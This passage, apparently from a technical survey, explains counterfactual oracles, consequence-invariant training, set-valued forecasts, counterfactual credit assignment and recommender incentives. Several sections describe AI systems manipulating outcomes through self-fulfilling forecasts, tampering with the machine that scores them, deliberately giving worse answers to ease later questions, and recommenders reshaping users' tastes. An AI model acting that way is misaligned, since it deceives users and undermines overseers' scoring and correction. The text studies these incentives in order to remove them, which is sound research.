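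This objective depends on only one potential outcome, what happens if nobody reads the answer, whereas a measure of harm depends on more than one. Erasing some answers at random lets researchers observe that outcome, just as a control group in a trial lets them observe what happens without the treatment.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network that received the company's identity and learned only from erasures.

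Consider the company that would make 6 if nobody read a forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of *p*, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*.

| Published forecast | Profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. In the experiment, its error during erasures fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. Raising the forecast to 7.8 wouldn't fix this, because the profit would rise again. A published forecast is accurate only if *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would be pushed toward 10.5.

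The design removes the reward for choosing an answer because of its influence, but the answer can still influence the world. Publishing the forecast of 6 still raised the profit by 1.8. Someone who knows how the market reacts can use the forecast to work out that the profit will be 7.8, but the oracle does not do this for them.

### Two copies of the world

A twin network is a diagram that shows an actual and a counterfactual version of the same events side by side. Balke and Pearl, whose example of two party guests appeared at the start, introduced it in 1994. Both versions share the same background conditions, such as the state of the economy, so they differ only because of the change under study.

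Everitt and colleagues drew the counterfactual oracle with an arrow from the answer to the actual state of the world, because people read the answer and react, but with no arrow from the answer to the counterfactual state. The reward depends on the answer and the counterfactual state, so no chain of arrows leads from the answer through people's reactions to the reward. They expected the same approach to help with other incentive problems, and designers can remove a similar path so that a system gains nothing by changing what its users want.

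The twin network compares the two worlds on a single occasion, but nobody can observe both. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, therefore describe a practical version in which a coin flip chooses between two modes. In read mode, people read the answer and the reward is 0, while in reward mode a machine scores the answer and nobody reads it.

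| | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Read mode | Yes | No |
| Reward mode | No | Yes |

An oracle can gain from influencing the world only if both answers are yes. If the modes alternate, both answers are never yes at the same time, although each kind of influence exists some of the time.

### Which questions work

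Suppose a doctor asks a counterfactual oracle whether a new treatment will work. If the doctor gives the treatment only when the oracle recommends it, nobody gets the treatment after an erasure, so there is no result to compare with the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that such a question is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the erased answers are scored.

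The answer also describes a world that its readers are not in. In *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Stuart Armstrong acknowledged that the answer "might not even mean anything real to us". How much this matters depends on the question. An estimate of how many people a flood would kill if nobody were warned is a good reason to issue a warning, even though the warning will make the estimate wrong. But a founder who asks whether her company will succeed wants to know about the world in which she and her investors have read the answer.

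Some questions become usable if people commit in advance to doing something after an erasure. In one of Armstrong's examples, funders are choosing among a million research projects. They promise that if an erasure occurs, they will pick two teams at random, support both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to outperform others most consistently, and they can act on its answer without having tested that team.

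Wei Dai suggested asking an oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over a future period. After an erasure, people would write their posts as usual, and a machine would measure how closely the predicted posts resembled the highest-rated real ones. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), Armstrong reported that the best suggestions for this type of oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work. People must do the work themselves only after an erasure, so if erasures occur once in 100 questions, they do it 1% of the time.

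Another entrant proposed having the oracle predict a message from the user to their past self. If an erasure occurs, the user lives without the answer for a week and then writes the most useful message they can. The oracle tries to predict that message, which might contain scientific results or warnings of disasters. The same entrant warned that a hostile AI could take control during that week and write the message itself. An accurate oracle would then deliver the AI's words to people in a world where that AI had not yet arisen. The answer could still be manipulative even though the oracle was scored correctly and was not aiming to manipulate anyone.

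Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that gets its reward after people have read its answer. It can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as the names of companies whose shares might do best next week. Its objective scores the actual outcome, so naming a company may still help make the answer true. Even with the list, a question is unsuitable if naming an unlikely possibility would make it likely.

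### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against the temptation to ask another oracle after an answer is erased, because the first oracle may predict that users will do so. The first oracle's best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads that answer, and this outcome may include people's reactions to the second oracle.

Suppose the managers of the company that would make 6 respond to every erasure by asking another identical oracle, until one answer gets through. If every oracle answers *o*, the company will make 4.2 + 0.6*o* even when an erasure hides the first answer. The best answer satisfies *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, so *o* is 10.5. The oracles give the self-fulfilling forecast again, even though no oracle can affect the outcome used to score it.

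The same problem arises without repeated questions if several firms run their own oracles and each randomly chooses, independently of the others, when to erase its answers. When one firm's answer is erased, the other firms' answers still influence the market. To avoid this, the firms would all have to erase their answers on the same occasions.

Erasures also have to be rare for the oracle to be useful, but the oracle learns only from them. If one question in 100 leads to an erasure, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. If each question is about profits a year ahead, each score also takes a year to arrive. An oracle that has learned little may give poor answers even though its incentives are right.

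### What the reward does not settle

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restates the design in machine learning terms. When the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it, the question is used for training. The correct answer comes from the world, which the oracle's answer has not affected, and the system keeps learning as the world changes. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a closely related method, which decides whether to use a question for training after the system has answered it. If the system can't predict that decision, it can't behave well only when its answers count towards training.

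Random selection does not determine what the system learns to aim for. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, and a capable system might find a way to affect that machine. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not optimise for this behaviour. He thought the worry was part of inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its training was meant to instil.

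Wei Dai then compared two systems that training might produce. One tries to make its answer close to the truth, and the other tries to make the machine report a good score. They behave identically as long as neither can tamper with the machine, so the designer can't tell from their scores which one training produced. Even the first might try to change the truth to match its answer if it could escape. Wei Dai concluded that the designer needs a system that acts as if it had no influence over the outcome, even when it does, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

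A trained system might also care about its score on later questions. It could then give a worse answer to the current question to make later ones easier. Evan Hubinger noted in the same discussion that some training methods reward this directly, because they select systems by their performance over many questions. He thought ordinary methods might also produce this behavior by accident. Wei Dai was less worried about gradient descent, because it should push the system away from sacrificing its score on the current question.

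These objections are about whether a system that scores well in training will still follow the same objective when it has new opportunities. They don't undermine the derivation of the best answer.

### Training without feedback from answers

The counterfactual oracle keeps learning from events that happen after it answers, so it needs erasures to keep its own influence out of its training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on data that people collected beforehand, which the system's answers can't have affected. The system, called the Predictor, is the central part of a design called Scientist AI. It estimates how probable a statement is, given a broad set of starting assumptions and that fixed dataset.

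Training must never reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause. This rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose published forecasts turn out best. The Predictor can still learn to predict what its answers will cause. People can later record those effects and include them in a larger dataset for a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training, and give it a formal definition based on symmetry. Take any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and the initial probabilities unchanged. If *Q* is a predictor, σ is the swap and *J* is the training objective, then

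*J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*)

In other words, a predictor and its swapped version must get the same score. The training steps have to respect the same symmetry.

The paper illustrates the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The Predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that the marker moves right. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, because the published number becomes the actual chance.

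Suppose a predictor's goal is to get the marker to +10. It can forecast a 75% chance of a right step whenever the marker is below 10, and 25% whenever it is above. All its forecasts would be accurate, so checking them against outcomes would reveal nothing wrong. It would even score better on squared error than if it always forecast 50%, with an expected error of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 instead of 0.25.

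Swapping left and right can reveal whether a predictor is steering the marker. A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of a right step at +5 must forecast a 75% chance of a left step at −5, so it can't pull the marker towards +10 from both places. But a predictor that always steers towards 0 treats left and right alike, so it passes the test.

The ideal answer, which follows exactly from the starting assumptions and the data, satisfies this symmetry. A partly trained predictor may not, because it can make lopsided mistakes. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that dangerous predictors are rare and that training has no reason to favour them. Their bound is

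probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. With invented values of one in a million for *R* and 100 for *C*, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities are small but does not measure them. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that consequence-invariance is difficult to verify by observing a system's behaviour. Their result responds to the worry about learned goals, but it depends on assumptions about training that would need testing.

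### Answers that stay true when people read them

A Predictor trained this way can answer questions about its own influence. In the earlier example, it should predict that the company would make 7.8 if the published forecast were 6, and 10.5 if the published forecast were 10.5. Each question has one answer because it specifies what people will read, but someone still has to choose which forecast to publish.

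Bengio and colleagues give that choice to the Scaffold, a separate program that people can inspect. It looks for a forecast that the Predictor would still endorse after taking the forecast's publication into account. If there are several, the Scaffold chooses by explicit rules, such as preferring the safest. If there are none, it can publish the forecast that comes closest.

Other proposals avoid the choice by asking the oracle only about a world in which its answer has no effect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, attributes this approach to earlier work by Bengio, Fornasiere and their colleagues, and objects that it describes the wrong world, since someone who reads the answer can't truthfully assume they never learned it. The objection is strong in the founder's case but weak in the flood case, where the reader wants to know what will happen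 without a warning.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a public forecast can remain correct after people react to it, which is what Heitzig wants from a forecast. But a question may have several such forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 discourages everyone enough to make 0.1 correct, and announcing 0.9 encourages them enough to make 0.9 correct. Announcing 0.8 would also be correct, but it is unstable because people's reactions to a slightly different number would lead away from 0.8. An oracle that picks one of the three is making a decision about the company that the founder did not ask it to make.

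Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set *C*. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is the baseline *f*(∅), which is 0.4 in the example. The announced set must satisfy

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}

The right-hand side contains the result of announcing each possible part of *C*, and of announcing nothing. If readers narrow *C* down and act on any part of it, the resulting chance of success will therefore still be in *C*. Every value in *C* can arise in this way.

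Under a weaker rule requiring only that *f*(*C*) be in *C*, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} would both qualify, and so would the useless answer "anything from 0 to 1". Under Heitzig's rule, there is always a smallest qualifying set by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because adding values to *C* can only add to the results on the right.

In Heitzig's model, the chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 0.4 lowers it to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 lowers it to about 0.23, and the sequence continues down towards 0.1. If the oracle may report only ranges, and people react to a range as they would to its midpoint, the smallest answer that satisfies the rule is the range from 0.1 to 0.4.

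The lower end is the forecast that people would reach by repeatedly asking for an updated number. The upper end is what would happen with no answer, which is also what a counterfactual oracle would report. For the company that would make 6, the range is 6 to 10.5. If people don't react to the answer, the two ends are the same.

The full example is more complicated because Heitzig assumes that uncertainty unsettles people and pulls the chance of success back towards 0.4. Without the restriction to ranges, the smallest set then contains the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered points above them. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because a sequence that starts at 0.4 never reaches them. Heitzig also offers a rule that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. The resulting range, from 0.1 to 0.9, treats all three forecasts equally but gives the founder very little information.

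Either rule prevents the oracle from choosing the answer it prefers, but the designer still has to choose the rule. The smallest answer also depends heavily on the baseline. If the start-up had a 0.82 chance of success without an answer, the range would be 0.82 to 0.9 instead of 0.1 to 0.4, even though people would react to each announced number as before.

Heitzig presents the method as a possible rule for the Scaffold, but notes that a Scaffold publishes one answer rather than a set. Another open problem is how to estimate people's reactions to announcements that nobody has made. A designer could learn the baseline by hiding some answers at random. But each possible range is a different announcement, and the designer can observe the outcome of only the one the oracle makes.

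## Giving each agent or action its share of the credit

An oracle that works alone gets a score for its own answer, but agents on a team often share one score, which doesn't show whose action produced the result. A single agent has the same difficulty if it acts hundreds of times before it receives a reward. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and many of their solutions compare the actual result with what would have happened if one action had been different.

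### The difference reward

Suppose three robots deliver parcels in a warehouse that has a narrow aisle and a longer route. A robot alone in the aisle makes 10 deliveries an hour, but two robots sharing it make only 6 each. A robot on the longer route always makes 5. In the first hour, robots A and B use the aisle while C takes the longer route. In the second hour, A takes the longer route, B uses the aisle, and C is idle with a flat battery.

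| | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| A's route | Aisle | Long way |
| A's own deliveries | 6 | 5 |
| Team's deliveries | 17 | 15 |
| Team's deliveries if A had stayed parked | 15 | 10 |
| A's difference reward | 2 | 5 |

If A learns from the team's total, it will learn to prefer the aisle, because the total was higher in the hour when A used it, though only because C was working then. A will also learn to prefer the aisle if it is rewarded for its own deliveries, since these leave out the 4 deliveries that B lost by sharing the aisle. The difference reward is the team's result minus the result with A's action replaced by a default. With this reward, A will learn to prefer the long way, which is correct because in either hour the team would have made 3 more deliveries with A on the long way than with A in the aisle.

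The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this kind of reward at NASA around 2000. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, define it as

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* with agent *i*'s action replaced by the default)

where *z* is the combination of everyone's actions and *G* is the team's result. They named it the Wonderful Life Utility after Frank Capra's film, because with a default of doing nothing it compares the world with one that lacks the agent.

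The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action, so it cancels when two actions are compared on the same occasion. Subtracting it still helps because a learning agent compares results from different occasions, on which the other agents did different things. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the problem with stock options, which give every employee a reason to help the company. In a large company, however, an employee can hardly see the effect of their own work on the share price. A team score has the same weakness, which gets worse as the team grows.

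Any default preserves the ranking of the agent's actions, but some defaults remove more noise than others. Wolpert and Tumer found that using an agent's average action as the default usually works better than using no action, even when the average is something the agent could never do, such as a third of each of three moves.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested such rewards on a set of measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. One agent per device decided whether to include it, and the aim was to bring the average error of the included devices as close to zero as possible. With 100 devices, agents whose reward compared their action with their average action did best, a simple search came second, and agents that learned from the team's result made poor progress. With 1,000 devices, the best agents' lead over the search grew to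 a factor of twenty.

### Two agents who can replace each other

Suppose two robots both go to fetch an urgent order, which is worth 12 points to the team if at least one of them fetches it. If either one had stayed behind, the other would still have fetched the order, so each gets a difference reward of 12 − 12 = 0. As with the two campfires, neither gets credit for a result they produced together.

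The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole result. Imagine the members joining the team one at a time, and record how much each adds on arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = average over orders of [*v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)]

Here *v* is the result that a given group would achieve. Whichever robot arrives first adds 12 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 6. The shares always add up to the team's result minus the result with no members, and a member that never changes the result gets nothing.

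A fair division of a past result is not necessarily a good reward for future actions. Suppose each trip to fetch the order takes 1 point off the team's score, so the team scores 10 if both robots go and 11 if only one does. If one robot goes, the other gets a Shapley value of (11 − 1)/2 = 5 for going too and 0 for staying behind, so both have a reason to keep going even though one trip is wasted. In the warehouse aisle, A would get a Shapley value of 6 for sharing the aisle and 5 for going the long way, so the worse choice would again earn the higher reward.

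When both robots go, each gets a difference reward of 10 − 11 = −1, which correctly gives either one an incentive to stay behind. But if both learn this at the same time, neither fetches the order. Either could then gain 11 by going, so both may start going again. The difference reward correctly scores one agent's change when the others keep acting as before, but it does not coordinate agents that change together.

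Language model training now uses both kinds of credit. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among a group of answers that a model writes to the same problem. The group's value depends on how many valid lines of reasoning it covers. If two answers follow the same line, removing either one leaves the group's value unchanged, so a reward based on removal gives both zero. The Shapley value splits the credit for that line equally between them.

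*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared difference rewards with credit averaged over many groups in teams of language models, and favoured difference rewards. It reports that teams using them ranked the right answer first or in the top three more often, while results for the top ten were similar. The paper's explanation is that averaging dilutes the credit for a decisive move and steadily rewards habits such as summarising other agents' comments well.

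### COMA

To compute a difference reward, someone has to choose a default action and work out what would have happened under it, usually by rerunning a simulation for each agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method that needs neither a default action nor these extra simulations.

COMA trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the team's future reward *Q*(*s*, *u*) from the state *s* and the combination of all agents' actions *u*. The critic sees everything, but only during training. Afterwards each agent acts on its own limited observations. To judge one agent's action, COMA keeps the other agents' actions fixed and averages the critic's estimates over everything that agent might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do it:

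*A*ᵢ(*s*, *u*) = *Q*(*s*, *u*) − Σ πᵢ(*u*′) *Q*(*s*, *u* with agent *i*'s action replaced by *u*′)

The sum runs over the agent's available actions *u*′, and πᵢ(*u*′) is the probability that the agent chooses *u*′. The result is called the action's advantage.

Suppose robot A is equally likely to choose either route. In the first hour, the team makes 17 deliveries if A uses the aisle and 20 if A goes the long way, so the baseline is 18.5. In the second hour, the figures are 12 and 15, so the baseline is 13.5. In both hours, the aisle has an advantage of −1.5 and the long way has an advantage of +1.5, so C's flat battery no longer affects what A learns.

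The critic takes the other agents' actions as input, so it needs only one output for each action of the agent it is evaluating. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

Wolpert and Tumer had noticed a problem with comparing an agent's action with its own average. As the agent learns, its action probabilities change, which changes the average and therefore the reward it is learning from. Foerster and colleagues avoid this problem by using the average only as a baseline in a policy gradient, which is the direction in which training shifts an agent's probabilities. They prove that the baseline doesn't change this direction on average.

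For each action the agent takes, training moves the policy along ∇log πᵢ(*u*ᵢ), the direction that makes the action more likely, by an amount proportional to the advantage. Let *b* be the baseline. It depends on the state and the other agents' actions but not on which action agent *i* happened to take, so it comes outside the sum:

E[*b* ∇log πᵢ(*u*ᵢ)] = *b* Σ πᵢ(*u*ᵢ) ∇log πᵢ(*u*ᵢ) = *b* Σ ∇πᵢ(*u*ᵢ) = *b* ∇1 = 0

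The middle step holds because the gradient of a function's logarithm is the function's gradient divided by its value. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient for the team's reward.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft. A separate agent controlled each unit and could see only as far as the unit's weapons could reach. The table shows the average percentage of battles won over 35 training runs. The second column shows the better of two versions in which each agent had its own critic. The third is for agents with a central critic and an ordinary baseline, which averages over all the agents' actions instead of just one agent's.

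| Team | Own critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

Changing only the baseline added between 4 and 10 points. In the mixed team, though, COMA did worse than a simple rule that had units advance and attack one enemy at a time.

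### The same objective, learned faster

COMA's agents won more battles because they learned better from the same reward. Every agent still tried to maximise the team's total reward, which is an actual-outcome objective. With unlimited practice and a perfect critic, the ordinary baseline would push the agents in the same direction, on average, as COMA's counterfactual baseline.

A penalty for side effects or harm changes what an agent should do even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Without the harm penalty, an agent with a complete model of the two treatments would have no reason to prefer treatment 1. A difference reward cannot provide a reason to avoid harm that the total leaves out. If the warehouse's total counts only deliveries and robot A smashes a vase on the way, neither term of A's reward includes the vase.

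A poor default therefore makes learning noisier when it is used in a difference reward, but in a measure of harm it can change which actions count as harmful.

Some methods that use counterfactual credit fall outside the proof because they add a reward instead of subtracting a baseline. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) give each agent a bonus for actions that, compared with what its policy would usually do, change the situation in ways that affect how opponents respond later. They report better results against unfamiliar opponents. But the bonus depends on the agent's action, so it does not cancel, and an agent could in principle pursue influence even when that makes winning less likely.

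### Luck and skill over time

Ordinary policy gradient methods credit an action with all the rewards that follow it, even those it didn't affect. Many also give more credit to recent actions, which works badly if the important action came early. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) proposed using what happened later to work out which actions mattered.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a football match. Alice plays badly in a game with children she has never met, but her teammate Megan is excellent and they win. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Alice didn't know beforehand how good Megan was, so an ordinary baseline would be 0.5, and the win would reinforce everything she did by 0.5. If she knows afterwards that a team with Megan wins 90% of the time, the baseline becomes 0.9, and the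 win reinforces her mistakes by only 0.1.

This is legitimate because Megan's skill did not depend on how Alice played. Suppose the baseline also uses a match report that describes Alice's own play. If her team wins 70% of games when she plays well and 30% when she plays badly, the baseline is 0.7 after good play and 0.3 after bad play. The advantage averages zero in both cases, so she learns nothing from playing well. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent attributes every result to chance.

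The proof for COMA shows where the bias comes from. It weights each action by πᵢ, its probability before the result is known. Once the baseline uses hindsight information φ, the right weight is the probability of the action given φ. The sum is still zero if φ carries no information about the action, because the two probabilities are then equal, but otherwise the terms generally don't cancel.

Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one network to extract information from the whole episode and another to predict the agent's action from that information. The first network must extract information that predicts the final reward but doesn't help the second network predict the action. When this succeeds, the updates are unbiased and the advantage estimates are no noisier than with an ordinary baseline.

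The test world has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and use the key to open a door in the third for a reward of 1. In the harder version, the apples are all worth 1 or all worth 10, chosen at random for each episode, so the agent's total reward is very weak evidence of whether picking up the key was worthwhile. The new method learned to open the door quickly and consistently, while a standard method needed about 3 billion steps to do so 80% of the time. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task.

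In a simpler task, the new method did slightly worse than the standard one when there was almost no noise. The extracted information still revealed a little about the action, so the agent attributed some of the reward it had earned to chance.

### Would the reward have come anyway?

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), make use of exactly the information that Mesnard and colleagues try to remove. If a reward reveals which action the agent took earlier, that action probably helped to produce it. They measure the contribution of action *a* in state *s* to a later outcome *u* as

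*w*(*s*, *a*, *u*) = P(*a* | *s*, *u*) / π(*a* | *s*) − 1

Suppose the agent picks up the key 20% of the time. The door opens only with the key, so the agent has picked up the key every time it gets the door's reward. For that reward, the contribution of picking up the key is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, and the contribution of leaving it is 0/0.8 − 1 = −1. The agent collects apples just as often with or without the key, so for the apple rewards the contribution of picking up the key is 0.2/0.2 − 1 = 0. The apples therefore add no noise to what the agent learns about the key.

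Although the method is called counterfactual, its formula compares how likely a reward is after different actions, without determining what would have happened in one particular episode. An agent can therefore estimate this comparison from experience, but it could not estimate the share of patients a treatment harms in the same way.

The 2019 method measured how much an action contributed to reaching a later state, and Meulemans and colleagues show that this can fail badly. Suppose the state in the third room includes the number of apples the agent is carrying. Picking up each apple contributed to reaching that exact state, so each pickup gets credit for the open door. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method credits each action with everything that follows. Measuring contributions to the reward itself avoids this, because opening the door earns the same reward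 however many apples the agent has.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, point out that the method applies the contribution formula only to later rewards and still credits the immediate reward to the action in full. In their test, an agent decides at the start whether to take an umbrella, then receives 49 random rewards before learning whether the choice was right. The random rewards obscured the effect of the choice even when the agent knew the exact hindsight probabilities. Applying the formula to the immediate reward as well made learning much faster, and in a separate two-action test it cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. Ramesh and colleagues found that standard methods remain preferable when useful feedback comes soon after an action.

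*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) instead treats a single agent's actions as members of a team and divides the credit among them with Shapley values. In a two-step version of the paper's main example, the agent first chooses between a game of skill, where the right second action wins 1 point and the wrong one wins nothing, and a coin toss that wins 1 point half the time whatever the agent does next. The agent currently picks at random at both steps. In one episode, it chooses the game of skill and wins.

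| Actions drawn again at random | Average result | Fall from the actual 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the choice of game | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Only the second action | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The choice of game gets a credit of 0.125, the average of 0.25 and 0 (0.50 − 0.50). The second action gets 0.375, the average of 0.50 and 0.25 (0.50 − 0.25). An ordinary advantage would give the choice of game no credit, because an agent that plays at random averages 0.5 in both games.

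Li and colleagues calculate what would have happened by reusing the recorded result wherever the state and action match the original episode and drawing a new one at random wherever they differ. This assumes that luck in one situation is independent of luck in another. No data could confirm that assumption, but it matters much less here than in a measure of harm, because rewarding the agent with these credits leaves the best policy unchanged, as Li and colleagues prove. Shapley values caused trouble for the two robots because each received only its own share, but here a single agent collects all the shares.

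### Teams of language models

Shared rewards can encourage free-riding, because a model that adds nothing gets the same reward as the one that solved the problem. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this with two language models that solve mathematics problems together. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer.

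During training, the Solver also attempts each problem without the Thinker's help. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of the Solver's own answer. It is positive if the Thinker turned a wrong answer into a right one, zero if the Solver did equally well alone, and negative if the Thinker made the Solver's answer worse. The Solver's own attempt does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its score as a baseline leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged. Without the Solver there would be no answer to compare with, so the Solver's reward instead combines the joint and solo scores.

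The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training with each kind of reward. MATH500 contains 500 problems like those used in training, and AMC23 contains 40 competition problems.

| Base model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, counterfactual | AMC23, shared | AMC23, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
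| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are 5 to 11 problems out of 500, each from a single training run. The larger changes on AMC23 are 4 to 6 problems, and one of them is a decline. With a different training algorithm, counterfactual credit lowered the MATH500 score of another model, Olmo 3 7B, from 87.0% to 84.4%. The comparison also does not adjust for the computing time that the extra attempts take. The results suggest that counterfactual credit can help such a pair, but not that it does so reliably.

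The pairs did learn to work together. When Li, Tian and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by about 1.5 points for two larger ones. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines three rewards for teams of models that call external tools. Each model gets a shared reward for a correct answer, a Shapley-based reward for its own contribution, and a reward for using its tools well.

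### Learning the default action

COMA averages over a list of possible actions, but no list can include every angle of a steering wheel. A designer could average over angles drawn at random, but the critic's estimates are unreliable for angles the agent has rarely tried. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) instead draws the default action from the agent's own past actions. As it settles into a way of driving, the default comes to resemble the agent's usual actions.

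Huang tested the method, called SAFE, in a simulation where a tight group of cars meets oncoming vehicles on a highway. The table gives the collision rates of SAFE, COMA and QMIX after training, averaged over three runs. QMIX combines separate values for each agent into a value for the team.

| Cars and obstacles | SAFE | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cars, 1 obstacle | 2.9% | 4.8% | 85.9% |
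| 3 cars, 2 obstacles | 6.7% | 75.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 cars, 2 obstacles | 8.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 7 cars, 2 obstacles | 9.1% | 50.0% | 42.3% |

Much of the gap may be due to the limited actions available to COMA and QMIX, rather than to how they assign credit. They could choose only among five manoeuvres, such as changing lane or slowing down, in a task that needs fine steering. Huang's comparison with other methods that could steer freely, using three cars and two obstacles, is a better test. SAFE also beat a version of COMA adapted to continuous steering, and a version of itself whose default was always to drive straight ahead.

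Using a single past action as the default worked better than averaging the critic's estimates over 30 or more, which is hard to explain because averaging should make a baseline steadier. Huang suggests that the extra samples introduce bias. But by the argument used for COMA, a baseline that does not depend on the agent's current action introduces no bias, whether it uses one past action or averages over 30.

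## Removing the incentive to manipulate people

A recommender system is software that picks what a website shows each user. Even a perfect method for assigning credit would credit the system with clicks it earned by changing what people like. Suppose a user visits a site twice, and each time the system shows either a cooking video or a political rant. At first, the user has a 60% chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 40% chance of clicking on a rant. Showing a cooking video on the first visit doesn't change these chances, but showing a rant changes them to 30% for cooking and 90% for rants on the second visit.

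Showing cooking twice earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 clicks on average, while showing rants twice earns 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. A system that maximises clicks therefore gives the user a taste for rants. The designer could penalise rants, but would then have to decide which tastes are good for people. Several methods instead try to remove the reward for changing tastes.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decision as a square, its score as a diamond and everything else as circles. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the recommender's diagram, the user's original tastes shape the system's model of the user, which informs the system's choice of videos. One arrow runs from the videos directly to the clicks, because people click on what they see. Another runs from the videos to the user's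 later tastes, and a third from those tastes to the clicks.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if its average score would change if that variable responded as though the agent had made some other decision, while the actual decision still had all its other effects. This must be true whichever of the best policies the agent follows. In the example, the best plan is to show rants twice, which earns 1.3 clicks. If the user's tastes developed as they would after a cooking video, the same two rants would earn 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the system has an incentive to control the user's tastes.

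Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score. Here, a chain leads from videos to later tastes to clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence later tastes. The user's original tastes also affect clicks, but no arrows lead from the decision to them, so it allows no incentive to influence them. The diagram shows whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

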